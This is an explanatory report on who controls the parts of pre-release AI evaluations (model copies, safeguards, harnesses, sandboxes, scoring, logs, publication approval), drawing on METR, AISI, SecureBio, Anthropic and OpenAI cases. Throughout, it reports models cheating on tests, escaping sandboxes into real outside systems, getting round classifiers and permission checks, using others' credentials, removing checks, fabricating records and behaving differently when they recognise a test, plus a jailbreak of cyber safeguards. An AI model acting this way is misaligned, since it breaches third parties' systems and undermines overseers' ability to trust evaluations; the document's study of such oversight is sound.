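# Who controls the evaluation environments used for pre-release testing of AI systems

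## What a test environment consists of and who can control each part

Pre-release testing takes place before the public or paying customers can use an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want to know what a new model can do, including harmful tasks such as planning a cyberattack, and how well the protections around it work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, says a company's internal teams do this in two stages, assessing the model's capabilities first and then the protections. Outsiders may confirm the findings, use somewhat independent methods or supply expertise that the company lacks.

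In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, wrote that it wanted to check companies' safety claims, help developers fix weak safeguards and warn ministers early of new risks. It also cautioned that the science of testing was too new for a test to certify a system as safe.

The evaluation environment consists of the copy of the model, the connection to it, the sealed computers, the tasks, the scoring rules and the records. Whoever controls these parts has some control over the result, often a good deal, even when they act in good faith. In a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, stated the usual worry that "companies write their own tests and they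 grade themselves". Each part can have a different owner, which makes it harder to hand the whole test to someone else.

### One cyber test from start to finish

A developer may want to know whether a nearly finished model could break into a company network without human help. To find out, the tester builds a small simulated network, hides a "flag" (a string of letters and numbers) on one of its machines, and has the model try to find it, as AISI does in its cyber tests.

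The tester first needs a copy of the model. Training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and the developer chooses which one to hand over. An early checkpoint gives the tester more time, but later training may add abilities that go untested. AISI has considered doing most of its work on early "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but acknowledged that the definition of "sufficiently similar" was an open question. The developer can also offer a variant without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

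Safeguards, the filters and monitors that a developer adds to a released model, can also be on or off during a test. OpenAI describes classifiers for GPT-5.6 that watch the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway. With these running, the imagined model might be stopped at its first suspicious command, and the tester would learn about the filter but very little about the model. With them off, the tester gets closer to measuring the model's full ability, but under conditions that no ordinary customer will meet. Both are reasonable to measure, but results from one setting can be mistaken for results from the other. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, asks evaluators to record the setting and justify it.

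The tester then connects to the model through an interface, usually an API, which takes in text and sends text back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators get only this black-box access, not white-box access, which would let them examine the model's internal workings. Some arrangements fall in between. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models, so it left them out of one part of its study of cheating.

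An interface can also distort a result without anyone noticing. A provider may serve a compressed copy of the model, or one with a shorter memory, and the International Network warns that overall scores may not reveal the fault. It suggests comparing early results with published ones, including the developer's own, though a tester who uses the developer's results is relying on the company it is there to check. The tester's questions also go to the developer's servers, so AISI has asked for guarantees that developers will not log them.

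The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines meant to keep them away from real systems. Whoever controls the sandbox decides, among other things, whether to connect it to the internet. In the cyber tests described in AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), AISI isolated the agents on virtual machines but gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Testing without internet access might understate what the model can do, but allowing access lets the model look up a published solution and interact with real people outside the test.

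A model by itself only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, turns that text into actions. It gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands, returns the output and controls when the run ends. The harness affects scores about as much as any other part of the test environment. On one set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4 points.

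The harness's effect on results depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models and found reliability ranging from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error) to 0.85 on another. The harness can also affect safety results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which a model's measured tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when tested with the production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up, so a developer could truthfully publish either result.

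The harness also enforces a budget, normally counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI estimated how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A larger budget did not improve results on a health benchmark, but in cyber testing it can change a test's conclusion. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a risk threshold. A run at the higher limit cost AISI about $10 on average. The expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats, and whoever pays for the computing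 sets that number.

Whoever writes the tasks decides which dangers the test can detect. AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so our imagined model could fail at one kind of intrusion and do well at another that nobody thought to include. The tasks also need to be secret, because a model that saw the tasks in training may score higher than its ability warrants. AISI and Irregular both keep private task sets, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 that the US standards agency NIST had launched a programme that tests models on blind data. If a task looks artificial, the model may recognise the test and behave differently, and the International Network points out that a model can do this without mentioning it.

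Scoring depends on whether the model finds the flag, but the evaluator must also decide how to count runs in which it does so by cheating, for example by breaking into the scoring software. METR faced this decision when it used a set of software tasks to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Counting cheats as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an error range from 13 to 11,400 hours. These differences came entirely from the scoring rule, since METR applied all three rules to the same set of runs. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

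Nobody can apply those rules without the logs, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI reported that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in some of its cyber runs. Asking the models about it afterwards was little help, because they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Somebody has to read the logs, using software to narrow the search, and a party that receives only the final score has to trust whoever read them.

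The last part is the report, which the developer may have the right to approve. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions. It also wrote that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the evaluation should not be treated as robust formal oversight. Companies also publish their own documents alongside a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that these sometimes do not name the outside evaluators the companies used.

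### First, second and third parties

Testers are commonly classified by their relation to the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum of independence from first-party (in-house) through second-party (under contract to the developer) to third-party (independent) evaluation. They say third parties are free from conflicts of interest, have a wider range of expertise and respond faster to new problems, and they complain that policy debate about pre-release testing focuses on the other two groups.

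People often use the terms loosely and call any outsider a third party, hired or not. Even when applied strictly, the labels describe only who the tester answers to, not who controls each part of the test. In the METR case, METR chose its own tasks and scoring rules, but OpenAI controlled the model and the interface and had the right to approve the text.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

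A newer scheme, from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), divides control into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to choose what to test, set the tasks and measures, and write up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on, and over the terms on which others may use them. In the imagined cyber test, the tasks and scoring rules fall under design, and the checkpoint and interface fall under infrastructure. The safeguard setting falls under both, since the tester may want the filters off but the developer has to allow it.

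Design authority can be divided further into framework authority and content authority. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority is only the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. An expert who writes fifty questions for another organisation's test has content authority but may have no say over what a pass means. Authority over infrastructure depends on whether a provider can take the resources away at its own discretion. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, while free credits from a cloud company give partial authority at best.

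Crossing design with infrastructure yields four configurations. Adan and colleagues drew three of them from twelve African evaluation projects:

- Extractive collaboration: the participant controls neither. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed.
- Dependent innovation: the participant designs the test but cannot run or sustain it without someone else's resources. The team behind AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, relied on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI.
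- Constrained independence: the participant designs the test and holds at least part of the infrastructure, and money or scale is the limit. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran a speech-recognition study on grant-funded processors.
- Execution without design: the participant runs tests that others wrote, a pattern that appeared only in the authors' data on joint exercises between government institutes.

In the African projects, design authority without infrastructure authority never produced more than partial independence. The paper acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small, with twelve cases drawn from public documents. Still, the distinction applies to frontier models. If the developer keeps the only copy of an unreleased model on its own servers, no outsider has full infrastructure authority,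 however good the outsider's tasks are. On a strict reading, most outside pre-release testing is therefore dependent innovation.

The two kinds of authority make up "Power", the first element of a framework that also covers Access (the terms on which an evaluator gets resources), Adequacy (whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits its setting) and Independence. The framework is meant for judging whether an evaluator's arrangements could ever let it meet the minimum conditions that AEF-1, an existing standard, sets for a particular evaluation.

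Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as evaluation in which the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Besides this autonomy, the definition requires the operational capability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. For example, a small team might publish a scathing report and lose its model access a month later. It had autonomy and could run the test once, but it cannot check whether the next version is any better. Few present arrangements plainly meet all three conditions.

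### Four places to run a test

A test can run at the developer, which has all the parts of the environment in one place. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises testers to reproduce the tools, memory and filters of the real product. A developer already has these, while an outsider must rebuild them or ask the developer for them.

A hired firm can run the test on its own machines. It normally has its own sandbox and harness but reaches the model through the developer's interface, so the environment is split between the firm's machines and the developer's.

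The developer can instead give outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. The argument for it is that some questions cannot be answered through any interface. METR, for example, thinks it is impossible to establish without deep access to internal systems whether a future model that behaves better has improved or has only become better at evading the company's monitoring.

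Finally, a government institute or other independent facility can run the test on its own computers, with its own staff and secret tasks, but it too usually needs the developer's consent to access an unreleased model. The table shows who usually controls each part in each place, though individual agreements vary.

| Part | At the developer | At a hired firm | At the developer, with outsiders embedded | At a government or other independent facility |
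|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Developer | Developer | Developer; outsiders may ask for others | Developer, by agreement |
| Safeguards on or off | Developer | Developer, at the firm's request | Developer, at the outsiders' request | Facility, if the developer permits |
| Interface | Developer | Developer | Developer, with wider access | Developer |
| Sandbox | Developer | Firm | Developer | Facility |
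| Harness and token budget | Developer | Firm, sometimes with the developer's guidance | Shared | Facility |
| Tasks | Developer | Firm or developer, depending on the contract | Shared | Facility |
| Scoring | Developer | Firm or developer, depending on the contract | Shared | Facility |
| Logs | Developer | Firm; the developer may keep its own copy | Developer; outsiders can read them | Facility; the developer may keep its own copy |
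| Report | Developer | Firm, often after the developer's review | Outsiders, within agreed limits | Facility, within its agreement with the developer |

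## Testing that the developer runs itself

Anthropic does most of its pre-release testing itself and describes it in the "system card" it publishes with each model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and has enough detail for a reader to follow the testing from the training run to the launch.

### From training to launch

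Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those filters for vetted users. Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the model can do, and Fable to find out what an ordinary user will get.

Testing begins while the model is still in training. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. In biology, the ordinary model refuses enough questions to pull its score below its real ability, so Anthropic generally gave its red-teamers (people who try to extract dangerous help from a model) an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It also took several automated scores from that snapshot, but used the final version for the automated tests on novel weapons. Anthropic calls the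 earlier snapshot representative, but readers can't check this. The card's summary of findings also reads as if every test used the final snapshot, which doesn't match the details two pages later.

Outside specialists helped write many of the biology tasks. The biosecurity group SecureBio worked on two long virology exercises with Deloitte and Signature Science, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped build an RNA-design challenge on which 57 people set the human baseline. In Adan and colleagues' terms, these partners have content authority, while Anthropic keeps framework authority because it decides what score should cause concern. Anthropic set that score at 0.80 for the two virology exercises, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

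Anthropic can also change a test between one model and the next. It recently updated its version of a multiple-choice virology test with images, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not think the shift matters, and in this case it probably doesn't, because both models score far above the expert average of 0.221 on either version.

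People grade some of the results. A panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists judged Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise with the outside firm Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'.

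No formula exists for turning these results into a verdict, so Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the few specialists a novel weapons programme would depend on, a threshold the company calls CB-2. It decided that the model could not, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

For the alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, Anthropic used material that an outside tester would not normally have. Staff reviewed training transcripts, monitored colleagues' use of the model before launch and examined the model's internal workings. They also ran an automated audit of its behaviour.

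Anthropic then decides whether to release the model, and the outside evaluators it engages only advise. It gives them versions with or without refusal training and says their findings contribute to its risk ratings and launch decisions. METR, for instance, tested Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers.

Besides the system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. These follow their own timetable, so a new model may appear with only an update to the last report. The August 2026 report, published with redactions, describes the position as of 15 July. In the September system card, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low", having previously called it "very low".

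### The case for testing in-house

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* why outsiders would struggle to reproduce a developer's real tools, permissions and monitoring systems. They want developers to have outside evaluators work on site, but much of their reasoning also supports testing by the developer's own staff.

Some of the most serious risks depend on what jobs a company gives its own models, what it lets them access, and which of their actions a monitor will check. A developer could recreate this setup for a remote tester, but the tester would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original. Small details can matter a great deal. METR found that changing one setting in Anthropic's systems caused the software to misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, which made the company much less likely to monitor it. METR called the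 flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy built from a written description might well have left out the flaw.

Even an accurate copy of a developer's environment becomes outdated. Developers keep fine-tuning their models, giving them new tools and permissions, and fitting them into new workflows. They also frequently update their training and operating environments, and someone would have to repeat each change in the copy. Charnock and colleagues think this could cause more errors than working on site, and possibly more work for the developer.

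Remote testing also gives people outside the developer sensitive access. The tester may need credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who obtained them could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor. The danger may be greatest with white-box access, so developers have the most reason to withhold it, even though outside testers would learn the most from it.

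In-house staff can start monitoring a model early and continue for a long time. Before launch, Anthropic's monitoring of its own employees' use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a random sample of a thousand outputs would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case. A well-designed test can provoke rare behaviour, but only if someone already suspects that behaviour.

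The developer can also compare its tests with real use. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this in a study published on 3 November and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how the same models behaved in similar real situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. An outsider would have needed OpenAI's records to do the same.

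Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a similar advantage in self-driving cars. Waymo's mileage records let researchers compare crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Public crash databases don't allow that comparison because they leave out how far the cars drove. Lin and colleagues do not think the operator's involvement makes such a study invalid, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

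### The case against

An AI company has an interest in the results of its safety tests, as Waymo did in what its mileage showed. When Anthropic released the next versions in November, its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), advertised achievements from pre-release testing, including solutions to two open problems about black holes. The company was collecting marketing material while it was supposed to be finding out whether to release the models.

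This interest can affect the outcome even if the developer falsifies nothing, because it can influence which tests the company builds, which results it treats as decisive and which scores it publishes. Anthropic acknowledges how much depends on the tests themselves. In a post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and warned that results can change with details as small as the arrangement of the answer options.

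The Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 shows a developer deciding how much a result should count. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and no longer distinguished between strong models. These are sensible reasons, but they would also have been reasons to distrust a low score, and a reader cannot know whether Anthropic would have raised them in that case.

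Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, complains more broadly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then settles the risk category by "vibes". He thinks this usually produces good decisions, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he wanted to know what number would have met the threshold.

In the September card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. If the test is a factor of 2, METR's central estimate is just below it and its upper estimate is well above it, so Anthropic,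 which had also set the threshold, could defensibly have decided either way.

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, do little to commit them to outside testing. Charnock and colleagues collected the relevant clauses. Anthropic promises evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes external evaluations "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it could use no outside testers for a particular model and still argue that it had kept its promise.

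Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which would at least have different employees do the checking. The researchers also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They scored only what the companies had written. A company may do more than it promises, but nobody outside can hold it to the extra work.

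### What Anthropic's auditing missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. The company wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, and for recklessness about the harm the task might do.

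Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both, so it had some idea of what to look for, but its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and couldn't be solved using only the permitted targets. An outside team might easily have missed this gap too. An outside partner had built the exercises in which the incidents occurred.

Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, the model had to find a hidden flag but could reach it only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

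The company was cautious about applying these figures to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so those actions hurt nobody. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly made the same claim while on the real internet. The simulation cannot show how often the newer models would make that mistake.

Anthropic learned somewhat more by restarting Mythos 5 at chosen points in the original transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that the model's belief in a simulation was partly an excuse, although Anthropic found only weak support for this when it examined the model's internal workings.

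The investigation shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of in-house work. Anthropic eventually searched roughly 481 million transcripts, a scale few outsiders could match, and published findings that embarrassed it. Its first account, on 30 July, was more favorable to its models. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed set.

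Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, and its newer models do much better on them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may come from being better at recognising tests.

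### Models that recognise the test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. This ability limits every test environment, regardless of who controls the environment, because testers want to know how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

In 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of its alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards (quoted by Tangermann in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). Recognising a test can also spoil measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a benchmark of hard web searches, worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers.

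By November 2026, Anthropic was checking a model's internal states as well as its written output for awareness of being tested. In the method cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading those internal states reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

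cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the choices changed. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes the results look too good, and one that plays along with an obviously fictional scenario makes them look too bad. The 43% could include both. The figures also do not explain the sandbox results neatly. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, yet on this measure its awareness was close to that of Mythos 5.1, which did so in 21%. Training may well have made the newer models more careful, and nobody has published a figure for how much of the drop comes from awareness.

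A small outside experiment gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that offers an easy way to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it concerns a single task, but the comparison is useful because only the added line differed between the two conditions. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

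OpenAI compared six models' behavior in a test with their behavior in real use. The test checked whether a model respects warnings. According to Infobae, the models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the researchers wanted them to respect warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the researchers were checking whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models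 is a small sample. Still, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better under test and OpenAI's models behaved worse, so a tester cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

More realistic tests would help, but they become outdated as models improve. OpenAI reports that each generation of models is better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools and obstacles that look planted, so a model may recognise a test that its predecessor took to be real. Even a simulation built from real conversations can be unconvincing if its simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Using real tools would avoid that problem, but it can cause actual damage. Ryan reports that after its incidents Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, which makes its environments safer but probably also easier to recognise as tests.

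OpenAI therefore uses fixed tests mainly to compare models and catch regressions. It also monitors how models behave in training and in use, including use by its own staff, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Observation of real use is least affected by evaluation awareness, but it depends on logs that the developer holds. An outside tester who can reach the model only through the developer's interface can see that the model suspects a test, but has no record of its ordinary behaviour for comparison.

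## Outside testing through an interface the developer supplies

Outside groups usually test an unreleased model through an endpoint, an address on the developer's servers to which their software sends prompts. They rarely receive a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues say testing through an endpoint has been the typical form of third-party evaluation for frontier AI.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. To test a closed model before release, a tester has to accept the developer's terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, thinks the companies "have all the bargaining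 power".

Under this arrangement the developer still decides:

- which checkpoint the tester gets, and whether it is the one that customers will use
- when testing starts and how long it lasts
- how many queries the tester can send, since the developer runs the model and often provides the tokens free
- whether the safeguards are off, including refusals that training has built into the model
- whether the tester can see the model's reasoning
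- who can read the tester's queries
- what the tester may publish

### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The METR report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an unusually full log of METR's access. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. On 5 November it got an endpoint that displayed the model's reasoning, but without "zero data retention", a commitment not to store what the user sends. It received another checkpoint on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat that checkpoint as final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR collected its published results for the final model after the bug warning, so they cover at most the second week of access.

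A smaller problem came from the interface itself, which could not return several replies to one prompt, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest ever, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The limitation probably added computing time but did little harm to the result.

METR also needed information it could not get through the endpoint, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them, which an outsider can hardly do by sending prompts.

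METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, but limited that conclusion to the dangers of AI greatly speeding up AI research and AI sustaining itself outside human control. It did not assess alignment or misuse. It also left out sabotage of the developer by its own models, because a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the company. METR reviewed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, but described this evidence as weak.

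When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, it had better access, including the railfree version, a guide to OpenAI's own harness and information about internal incidents. But its main measurement failed because the model cheated so often. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own tests.

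### Filters, refusals and the calendar

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the biological content filters, which sit outside the model, but the model could still refuse. It partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In a protein-design exercise, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

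The missing filters also made it impossible to compare refusal scores fairly. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's score included the effect of the filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful prompts once customers had it. SecureBio also did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

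For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a railfree version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the launch candidate refusing the DNA-screening task outright. The railfree version found a known method that got past a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, although the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. Developers often finish safeguards late, which makes it hard for outsiders to test them before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the same difficulty at the UK's AISI. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards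 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

Outside testers are also getting less time. NPR reported in September 2026 that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's later Astra model in five business days, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. In 2024 AISI estimated that its lightest, automated tier of testing took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tier took several weeks. On those estimates, four days is enough to run automated tests but not to follow up a surprising result.

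The developer's access to the queries can also affect later tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the developer needs privacy to protect its model and the evaluator needs it to protect its held-out tests. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its evaluations, withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores so that nobody can optimise for particular tasks. These rules help, but the ban on training is a contract term, and an outsider would have trouble detecting a breach.

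Testers and developers also negotiate over publication. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic is developing three access tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's own principles for model assessments let a developer identify confidential information for redaction but not hide unfavourable findings. Reviewing a document is different from testing a model, but SecureBio could not keep to those principles if Anthropic applied the same approval requirement to model tests.

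### What black-box access cannot show

A black-box tester cannot see a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, said in its paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that it wanted to establish both how a model behaves and why. The reason matters because a tester has to judge whether good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

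Access to the raw reasoning helps, but reading it does not show whether a thought changed what the model did. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this, in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. A black-box tester could have noticed the association between this reasoning and covert actions, but could not have run the experiment, because a standard interface does not let testers rewrite a model's reasoning.

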